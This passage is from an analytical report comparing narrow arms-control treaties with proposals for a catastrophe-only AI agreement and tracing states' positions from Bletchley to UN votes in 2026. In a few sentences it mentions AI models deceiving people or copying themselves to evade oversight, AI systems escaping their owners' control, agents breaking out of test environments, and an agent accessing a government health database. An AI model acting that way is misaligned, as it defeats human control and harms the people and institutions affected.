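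States can also use the forum to negotiate something stronger. The UN climate convention mainly required countries to report and review their actions, and the Kyoto Protocol later added numerical targets for some of them. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that a large and varied group of states finds deep cooperation hard in a first trade agreement, but they expect this difficulty to disappear in follow-up agreements.

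This is a good reply, but it works only if the agreement changes what governments do at least a little. A government that reports an AI incident it would otherwise have hidden has changed its behaviour, so an agreement that produces such reports has some depth. If governments report only what newspapers have already printed, the forum has little to discuss. Information is also not enough unless governments act on it. Downs and colleagues observe that Japan repeatedly broke the naval treaty of the 1920s, and that American officials did little even about the violations they knew of or suspected.

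The most useful thing a thin AI agreement could do is reduce states' losses from a deeper one. Part of the leader's loss from training limits comes from the risk that its rival would secretly exceed them. Several years of honest incident reports and joint tests might reduce that fear. In the three-state example, the leader would sign only if they reduced its loss by more than 5 of its 7 points, and the rival only if they reduced its loss by more than 2 of its 4.

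## Did narrow arms control treaties succeed because they were narrow?

In July 1963 American and British negotiators in Moscow wanted to end all nuclear tests, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told them that he would allow no inspections. They therefore accepted a narrower ban, which covered tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground. They described this as a first step towards a complete ban, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, but more than sixty years later no complete ban is in force.

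The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and four later agreements are obvious precedents for a catastrophe-only agreement, because each deals with one kind of weapon or one activity. Most states have joined each of them. But the results were uneven, and the 1963 negotiators dropped the ban on underground tests, which mattered most to the arms race.

### The test ban and the tests it left out

Talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1955, a year after an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll in the Pacific with almost twice the expected force. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the people of another atoll. At first both sides tied a test ban to wider disarmament. The Soviet Union proposed it as part of a plan to cut armies and abolish nuclear weapons, and the Western powers also wanted progress on other measures, such as a halt to the production of bomb material.

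The United States and Britain dropped that link in January 1959, but reaching a treaty took more than four more years, mainly because of disputes over inspection. Instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western powers wanted to send teams to suspicious sites. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* reports that the Soviet Union refused more than three visits a year, while the United States eventually came down to seven. The two sides also disagreed about the size of the area to inspect and the nationality of the inspectors. Once they set underground tests aside, they finished the treaty in ten days, because each side could already detect the other kinds of test from outside the other's territory.

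About 125 states have joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The three original parties moved their tests underground. They set off an estimated 593 nuclear explosions of all kinds through 1963 and about 1,200 underground from 1964 on, based on the yearly figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

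The United States and the Soviet Union did not fully keep even the narrow rule. The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, and some American and Soviet tests did so. The two governments had not discussed what "debris" meant before they signed. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the United States counted gases as well as particles, while the Soviet Union counted only particles. Both found it convenient to keep their complaints out of the newspapers, and in 1971 an American official referred to a "gentlemen's agreement" on the subject.

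The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which benefited public health, but it did much less about the weapons themselves. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive.

The first step also took a long time to lead to a second. When other members tried to extend the treaty to underground tests in 1991, the United States said it would block any amendment. Governments finished a separate comprehensive treaty in 1996, after the Cold War. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025), that treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by nine more states, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification. It has still helped make testing unacceptable, and since 1998 only North Korea has announced a nuclear test.

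### Biological weapons without inspectors

Britain proposed in 1968 that governments negotiate over biological weapons separately from chemical ones. An agreement on chemical weapons looked harder to reach because armies had used them on a large scale and still held big stocks. The Soviet Union at first insisted on keeping the two together but agreed to separate them in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, opened for signature the next year.

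The convention now has 189 members, according to UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN's disarmament office. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Cost can hardly be the reason they haven't joined, since UNODA estimates Chad's share at 64 dollars.

The Soviet Union, one of the three depositary states of the Biological Weapons Convention, broke it almost at once. In the 1970s it built a secret biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted in 1992 that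 the military was responsible.

Diplomats then spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, and the verification that had been left for later was never added. Members exchange annual reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but these rely on each government's own account.

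Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are still negotiating over how to strengthen it. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva by CBW Events, describes a group that had already spent 50 working days on the task. In August 2026 the American delegation was questioning the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. According to the reports, the convention played a major part in the "underlying success" that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many people had feared. That may be right, but the convention's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the weapons' practical drawbacks, since they are difficult to aim and may infect the side that uses them.

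### Blinding lasers

In 1995 governments agreed on a protocol that bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet adopted them as a regular weapon, although a Chinese company was showing one at arms fairs. About 110 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China, but Iran and North Korea have not.

The protocol is extremely narrow. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, even if this sometimes blinds a soldier by accident. The protocol has no inspectors. Its record is good, since blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon of war, but members gave up very little. They kept every military use of lasers that they valued and had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier.

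### Two treaties with inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has one central aim, to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and gives its members unequal duties. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, and promise only to negotiate about disarmament in good faith. The other members may not acquire nuclear weapons, and they are subject to most of the inspections, which cover more than 700 declared facilities. In return, the treaty promises them help with peaceful nuclear energy.

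About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members. Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

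Narrow scope alone does not explain the success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes the treaty as a bargain that suited the great powers because it preserved their lead. They worked hard to uphold it, offering security guarantees to countries that complied and threatening those that did not. Cheating by a smaller state was also less alarming than cheating by a rival would have been, because the tenth country to get the bomb upsets the balance of power far less than the first.

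The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the best evidence that governments will join a treaty that subjects them to inspections. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and destroy both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants. Members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them, and in 2023 the United States finished destroying the last of the declared stockpiles.

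The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gave countries with a chemical industry a reason to join.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's most intrusive verification measure is the "challenge inspection", which a member may demand at any site in another member's territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's AI activities, notes that none has ever taken place. There have also been grave breaches. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and OPCW investigators later attributed further chemical attacks to its air force. The British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United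 Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* accuses Russia of using the nerve agent Novichok in Britain and toxic chemicals in Ukraine, which Russia denies.

| Treaty | What negotiators left out | Members and notable absentees | Outside checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Underground tests | About 125; not France, China or North Korea | None on site; states watch from a distance | Original parties stopped atmospheric tests, then carried out about 1,200 underground |
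| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Any ban on the five recognised nuclear powers' weapons | About 190; not India, Israel or Pakistan; North Korea says it has left | Inspections, mainly of states without nuclear weapons | Nine nuclear states; several secret programmes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Chemical weapons; verification | 189; not Israel, Egypt or Syria | None | Huge Soviet breach; no wide spread of the weapons |
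| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | All other military lasers | About 110; not Iran or North Korea | None | No regular use in war |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Biological weapons in general, which already had a treaty | 193; not Israel, Egypt or North Korea | Routine inspections, including of industry | Declared stocks destroyed; Syrian breaches |

### Was it the narrow scope?

All five treaties are narrow, so without broad arms treaties to compare them with, their record cannot show that they worked because they were narrow. The negotiations are better evidence, because diplomats sometimes removed something from a draft and one can see what happened next.

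The Western powers removed unrelated subjects from the test ban talks in 1959, but there was no treaty until 1963, when negotiators excluded underground tests and reached agreement within days. The British proposal on biological weapons also succeeded by leaving out chemical weapons, which armies cared about more, and governments needed another 21 years to finish a treaty on those. A narrow scope may well have been necessary, since a test ban tied to general disarmament would probably have failed, but it was not enough by itself.

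Supporters of a catastrophe-only AI agreement want to leave out rules on rights and content, which resembles what the Western powers did in 1959. The closest equivalent of the 1963 decision would be to leave out limits on frontier training and keep the rules that governments can check without inspectors.

A second explanation is that governments gave up weapons they did not much want. This fits blinding lasers well, and it also fits the American and British view of biological weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite British analysts who thought that biological weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". But the Soviet Union employed many people to make them, so it evidently saw some value in them. Low value also does not explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because nuclear weapons have great military value.

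The availability of substitutes better explains why these treaties succeeded. The superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because they could test underground. Nuclear powers could do without biological and chemical weapons because they had nuclear ones. Many countries without nuclear weapons could rely on a nuclear-armed ally. This explanation applies both to weapons that governments valued and to those they didn't.

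### The missing-substitute argument

Emery-Xu and colleagues see this observation as a warning about AI. They find no clear example of major powers agreeing to verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no military substitute. Small states have accepted such limits, but under the protection of larger states.

They consider several apparent exceptions. They argue that Britain and America could sign the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors because nuclear weapons were superior, so a Soviet violation would not have been a critical threat to them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to station nuclear weapons in space. Such weapons seemed to have little military use, anyone could watch the sky, and the treaty restricted deployment, which is easier to detect and respond to than development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile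 defences when they didn't work well. The United States withdrew once they began to look useful.

The argument is persuasive because it explains why states kept some promises and broke others, but there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to limit battleships, then widely regarded as the most powerful weapons at sea. Someone who explains this agreement by the availability of substitutes can point to cruisers, submarines and aircraft. That explanation may be correct, but it would be difficult to prove wrong, because almost any weapon has a substitute if one looks hard enough afterward.

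The superpowers also accepted intrusive checks on their most important weapons. Under the START I treaty of 1991, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that, once each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, an extra warhead added little to its security. They add that the treaty capped the number of deployed weapons but did not stop either side from developing the technology. Both replies are reasonable, but START still shows that great powers will open secret military sites to each other when they think more weapons would gain them little.

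Finally, very few technologies are both powerful and impossible to replace, so the lack of a precedent is based on only a handful of cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether verified limits on AI, a non-proliferation treaty or an international monopoly over the technology would be the most practical.

### What carries over to AI

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would resemble the treaties that major powers found easy to accept, because nearly all governments have renounced biological weapons and their armies have other weapons. But a state could break the ban in secret for years, which is also the weakness of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

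Limits on frontier AI training look different because governments expect advanced AI to help with intelligence, logistics, cyber operations, weapons design and the civilian economy, and no other technology does all of that. By the missing-substitute argument, limiting its training would be close to unprecedented.

Biological weapons seemed unattractive partly because they could harm the side using them. An AI system that escapes its owner's control has the same defect. If a government became convinced that systems above some level of capability would escape, it would expect to lose little of military value by giving them up, and could keep less capable models as a substitute. The leading states might then accept a limit that the historical record suggests they would otherwise refuse. But they would need to believe in the danger before an accident proved it, and to agree roughly on where it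 begins. A government that expected its own engineers to solve the problem would still have a reason to race to build such systems.

The test ban also suggests limiting things that rivals can observe from outside. Large data centres are a promising candidate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where these centres are. It would require states to gather their AI chips in declared facilities and would forbid large unmonitored clusters, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids undeclared production plants.

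But knowing where a data centre is does not reveal what its chips are doing. Satellite images may show the building and its power supply, but not whether the computers are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. In 1963 negotiators faced a similar problem in telling underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, and they left underground tests out of the treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military AI is probably even harder to verify than biological weapons, because software is intangible, changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses.

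The two treaties with inspections are more encouraging, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats them as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. They show that governments will admit inspectors to nuclear plants and private factories if the arrangements protect enough of what those governments value. But non-proliferation inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, whereas under a serious limit on frontier training, the United States and China would have to accept the heaviest checks. It would be easier for them to copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty more closely by restricting the spread of advanced chips and models to other countries while leaving their own laboratories unrestricted. That might reduce misuse, but it would do nothing about a dangerous race between them.

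AI may also leave less time to respond to a breach. The Soviet biological programme ran for almost two decades without upsetting the balance of power, because the other side had nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single violation involving a sufficiently powerful AI system might give the violator a lead that made later retaliation impossible. Inspectors would therefore have to discover a forbidden project while other states could still stop it, and those states would need a credible means of doing so. They would also want assurance that they would be no worse off than before if the agreement collapsed.

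## What have states accepted and refused, from Bletchley to the United Nations?

No government has yet had to decide whether to join a binding AI agreement limited to catastrophic risks. But since November 2023, governments have accepted or refused a series of summit declarations and UN texts. Some focused on frontier models and their worst dangers, while others also covered jobs, energy use, development and human rights. If a text's scope determines whether states join it, we would expect the states that stayed out of the broad texts to have joined the narrow ones.

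States have mostly not accepted narrow agreements more readily than broad ones. China signed a declaration on frontier risk in 2023 but not a more specific one six months later. The United States refused to sign a broad declaration in Paris in 2025, then signed another broad one in New Delhi a year later, less than two weeks after voting against a UN panel of scientists.

These texts are a weak test, because none is legally binding and signing one gave up very little sovereignty. But governments often explained their decisions, and their reasons are more informative than the lists of signatories. Negotiators can remove subjects that a government objects to, but a shorter list won't satisfy a government that objects to any international authority over AI.

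### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

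The Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence in the record for a narrow scope. The United States and China both signed a text about catastrophic risks even though they were already in a dispute over exports of advanced chips. But the declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and disinformation, and this did not stop China from signing.

The governments at Bletchley promised very little. They agreed to identify shared risks, develop their own policies and meet again, and accepted that these policies might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A government could keep all of those promises without changing any law. Bletchley therefore shows that rivals will describe a danger together, but gives almost no evidence of whether they would accept limits because of it.

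South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration on safety, innovation and inclusion. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union then agreed on a longer statement, which was much more specific about severe risks. It included the risks that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and that a model might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to define thresholds at which such risks would become severe.

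Those passages are closer to a catastrophe-only agreement than anything in the Bletchley text. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement. It probably did not object to the subject, since it had acknowledged much the same dangers at Bletchley, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul. Beijing may have disliked the plan for thresholds, which could have led to real obligations. Or it may not have wanted to associate itself with the other countries involved, because the leaders' declaration came from the United States and its close partners.

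The second explanation fits China's general approach better. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that China's position has been broadly consistent since Bletchley and that it wants international bodies that include every country and decide by consensus. If that is why China did not sign in Seoul, it would not have signed an even narrower statement from the same group of countries.

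### Paris and New Delhi

The later summits moved away from safety, and their names changed too. The "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 became the "AI Action Summit" in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026. CSIS sees the Paris declaration as part of a shift towards ensuring AI benefits the many rather than the few.

About 60 countries signed in Paris, including France, China and India. They called for inclusive, open, ethical and safe AI, and addressed access for poorer countries, AI's effects on work and its energy use. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who co-chaired with President Macron, said at the summit that governance was also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South".

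The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry" and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias. The British government complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security.

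Britain is the clearest case of a state that refused to sign but probably would have signed a text closer to a catastrophe-only agreement. But Britain had hosted Bletchley, and nobody doubted that it would join such an agreement. Vance's complaints are harder to satisfy. Removing the language on inclusion might have dealt with his worry about ideology, but he also complained about regulation and about safety itself, and a catastrophe-only text would be almost entirely about those two things.

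The United States joined the New Delhi declaration even though it was broad, which is evidence against the view that breadth kept the country from joining the Paris declaration. The New Delhi declaration covered skills, access to computing, scientific research, energy efficiency and economic growth as well as safety. On 20 February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," which suggested that the United States would stay out again. But when India published the declaration the next day, the United States was among the 86 countries that had joined, as were Britain and China.

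The most likely explanation is that the declaration created no means of governing anyone. It referred to voluntary initiatives and affirmed respect for national sovereignty. It also focused more on growth and the spread of AI than on restraint, which suited an administration that wants other countries to buy American technology.

More states signed as the summits' agendas broadened, but Britain invited a small group to Bletchley and India invited much of the world, so the totals mainly reflect the guest lists. Comparing the same government's decisions across summits gives better evidence of whether a broader agenda attracts states, and the American decisions are hard to explain by the agenda's scope.

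### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopted two broad resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* notes that both dealt with civilian uses of AI and combined warnings about its dangers with hopes for economic development.

In August 2025 the Assembly created two institutions, again by consensus and after long negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. A scientific panel of 40 members would assess the evidence on AI, much as existing bodies do for climate change and atomic radiation. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which excludes military AI, would bring governments together every year. According to CSIS, it covers the safe development of AI, poorer countries' lack of capacity, the compatibility of national rules, and the effects on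 economies and societies.

The UN launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025, with the United States absent, and held the first annual meeting in Geneva in July 2026. CSIS describes the text that set it up as a "minimum common denominator" on which governments could agree despite persistent disputes over substance. The Dialogue's agenda is very broad, but a government that dislikes broad rules has little to fear from it, because it is a forum for discussion and its members have no duty to act on what they hear.

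In February 2026 the Assembly approved the scientific panel's 40 members overwhelmingly, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against (AP 2026). The panel can't make rules, inspect laboratories or settle disputes, so by the usual measure of delegation, states give up almost no authority to it. The United States still opposed it, then soon afterwards signed a much broader declaration in New Delhi that created no new UN body. This suggests that the current administration cares less about what a text covers than about whether it strengthens an international institution.

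### A divided vote in November 2026

By late November 2026 even the broad consensus of 2024 had broken down. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. The draft was due before the full Assembly in December.

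Russia sponsored the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the countries in favour. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing nations.

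The draft also requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to a passage quoted in Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. North Korea sponsored the draft, China and Iran supported it, and the United States and Britain voted against it.

Rights could still be an obstacle. China and Iran would surely view a binding treaty that let citizens file complaints very differently. But governments can evidently tolerate language about rights when it has no consequences, so removing it from a non-binding text may gain no members at all.

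The opponents objected more to procedure than to subject matter or authority. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before its substantive discussions had begun. Britain pointed out that there was no consensus. The United States did object to the content, saying that the draft favoured some technologies and approaches over others.

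Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, dismissed such reasons as pretexts for delay. He may be partly right, since Western governments have been cautious about promising to share technology. Many would also have been reluctant to give Russia a diplomatic success while it was at war with Ukraine. Either way, the 2024 resolutions covered similar ground with the same legal weight in the same organisation and passed without a vote, so something other than scope must account for most of the difference.

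Zambia abstained for a more practical reason, the fixed cost of joining. It said that poorer countries had no secure funding to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue.

| Text or meeting | Main subjects | Who accepted | Who refused or objected, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Frontier risks, with some language on rights | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No participant refused |
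| Seoul ministerial statement (May 2024) | Severe risks; innovation; inclusion | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China took part but did not sign; its reason is unclear |
| Paris declaration (February 2025) | Access, work, energy, ethics and safety | About 60 countries, including China, India and France | United States: regulation and ideology. Britain: too little on governance and national security |
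| UN scientific panel (vote of February 2026) | Evidence on AI's effects and risks | A large majority of the Assembly | United States and Paraguay; Washington rejects UN governance of AI |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | Growth, access, skills, energy and safety | 86 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | Kratsios rejected global governance, but the United States signed |
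| Global Dialogue (Geneva, July 2026) | Safety, capacity, compatible rules, social effects | No treaty or declaration for states to sign | United States: opposed the Dialogue from its launch |
| Security Council briefing (September 2026) | Frontier safety and loss of control | No treaty or declaration for states to sign | United States: no new global governance structures |
| Russian draft resolution (November 2026) | Non-military AI, access and human rights | 79 countries, including China, India and Brazil | 57 against, including the United States and Britain, mostly over procedure |

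### Two American messages in one week

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

The next day the Security Council debated AI and international security. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to build "coherent global regulatory frameworks", according to the UN transcript, *Open debate of the Security Council*. Kratsios, answering for the United States, rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

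The two statements can be reconciled. Trump proposed a US-led effort that would use AI to check whether other states were making biological weapons, which the United States renounced long ago. The effort would enforce a rule already more than fifty years old, and he did not offer to let anyone check American AI. Kratsios was rejecting a body with power over the technology and the companies that make it.

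For supporters of a catastrophe-only agreement, Trump's offer is still the most encouraging American statement of that period. It shows that an administration hostile to most international bodies could favour verification when the subject was mass death and the burden fell mainly on others. A misuse rule might appeal for the same reasons. But American doubts about legally binding verification in the biological weapons talks show that the offer is limited even on its own subject.

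### The Security Council hears about loss of control

The closest thing to a direct test was the Security Council briefing of 23 September 2026, which France convened and Amodei addressed. NYU CIC's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. AI agents had recently broken out of their test environments, and on the day of the meeting the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

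France justified discussing AI in the Security Council by arguing that the technology makes dangerous expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and so falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Like the case for a catastrophe-only agreement, this argument rests on the severity of the risks. A pathogen that AI helped to design is plainly a matter for the Council, but few governments would raise bias in hiring software there.

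The United States still objected when the subject was narrower. According to NYU CIC, Kratsios warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator". He told other governments to legislate for their own people, as American representatives would for theirs. Trump had said much the same to the General Assembly the day before. IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no global government".

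France did not put a catastrophe-only agreement to a vote, so none of this amounts to refusing one. Kratsios said the United States supported dialogue, and he described its work with frontier laboratories to test new models. In the same week, the United States also agreed on an AI incident channel with China. But Kratsios objected to new global structures at a meeting about the dangers such an agreement would cover, so ethics or content rules can hardly have been his reason.

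Other members used the meeting to widen the subject again. dpa-AFX reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted technology companies to counter misinformation and hate speech and to submit to legal regulation and public oversight. He also said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. A chair can set a narrow agenda, but governments will still raise what matters to them, which for many is access to AI. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that year's General Assembly, up from five statements four years earlier, and control, accountability and fair access were prominent themes.

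### Which objections would a narrower scope meet?

According to CSIS's summary, the US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised international efforts for tending to promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and for China's growing influence over them. An agreement limited to catastrophic risks would address the objection to cultural agendas. But it would not reduce Chinese influence in whatever body ran it, and it might be more burdensome than the texts the plan criticised if it limited frontier training.

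The administration has also been publicly dismissive of catastrophic AI risks. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that the existential risks of AI were an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate "catastrophism". A year later Trump was still mocking claims that AI could "kill us all". A narrow agreement would leave out equity but still cover existential risk, which the administration also dismisses. Washington's testing of frontier models suggests that it takes some of these dangers more seriously than its speeches imply, but it has preferred to handle them domestically.

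American opposition is not fixed, either. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The Biden administration then backed the Bletchley Declaration, a General Assembly resolution and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Much of the shift since 2025 came from a change of government. A future administration might accept a broad text that this one would refuse, but negotiators can't bring about such a shift by deleting clauses.

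China's objections are almost the reverse. It wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and in September 2026 it called for a global framework based on broad consensus. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that Fu also called for humans to keep the final decision in military uses of AI, and for firm action against terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs that misuse it. A rule against misuse would fit what Beijing already says it wants.

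When China invokes sovereignty in these debates, it is usually complaining about American technology policy. Fu criticised exclusive groups of countries and pressure on states to choose sides. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that in a later Council debate, on 24 November, he opposed stretching the concept of national security, building technological barriers and using a technological lead to violate other states' sovereignty. Limiting an agreement to catastrophic risks would not address those grievances, and could add to them if the United States presented export controls on chips as a safety measure.

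China also gives up little by calling for consensus, because if every state has to agree before a rule takes effect, China can veto any rule it dislikes. Beijing's enthusiasm for global governance is therefore weak evidence that it would accept inspectors in its data centres. CSIS thinks China's support also helps it blunt American leadership and win influence while Washington withdraws. China has meanwhile promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which gives it an institution of its own to offer other countries.

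Russia accepts the UN as a place to discuss AI but wants each state to decide on its own controls. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that Russia's deputy representative told the Security Council in September that reducing AI's risks meant ensuring human control, and that states should decide on those controls at national level. He wanted dialogue to proceed by consensus between governments. Russia's sponsorship of a UN resolution two months later is consistent with this, since the resolution would give the UN a role in discussion but no power over Russian laboratories. Russia's objection, like that of the United States, is to international authority, so it would apply to a loss-of-control limit with outside inspectors even if the agreement covered nothing else.

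France and Britain are easier to satisfy, and both would probably join a catastrophe-only agreement. At the September meeting, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen supervision and build a global mechanism for governing AI. At the end of 2025, France had also joined Slovenia, Denmark and Greece in a statement on AI and international security. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the statement as acknowledging significant risks from irresponsible use. France has signed broad texts as well, so a narrow scope would not be its reason for joining. Britain asked for safe systems, transparent companies and better preparation for AI accidents.

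India has accepted nearly all of the texts. It joined those from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, wrote the New Delhi declaration and voted for the Russian draft. It has mainly sought a voice for developing countries and access to the technology, and an agreement limited to catastrophic risks would offer it less of both. CSIS found that many governments of the Global South also stressed sovereignty in 2025. They wanted states to shape the scientific panel, while many Western governments preferred independent experts chosen on merit. The same dispute would arise over any agreement that relied on scientists to decide when a model had become too dangerous.

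A narrow scope thus answers some American complaints about content and probably Britain's complaint about Paris, but it does not settle who should run the agreement. China wants the UN at the centre, and a small group led by the United States would revive its complaint about exclusive clubs. The United States objects even to a UN panel that only gives advice, so it would likewise object to an agreement run by the UN as global governance. The AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 avoided the problem by having only two members.

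## What does the US–China dialogue on advanced AI show?

The incident channel is one of several understandings on AI that the United States and China have reached since 2024. Together, they are the closest thing to a catastrophe-only agreement between the two leading AI powers. They concern nuclear weapons, terrorists, dangerous incidents and military decisions, and none contains rules on privacy, discrimination or online content. They also require very little, and none has inspectors or legal force. The only basis for the most recent one is the word of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

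### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had proposed giving that decision to a machine, so the statement changed little, but both had now endorsed one limit on military AI.

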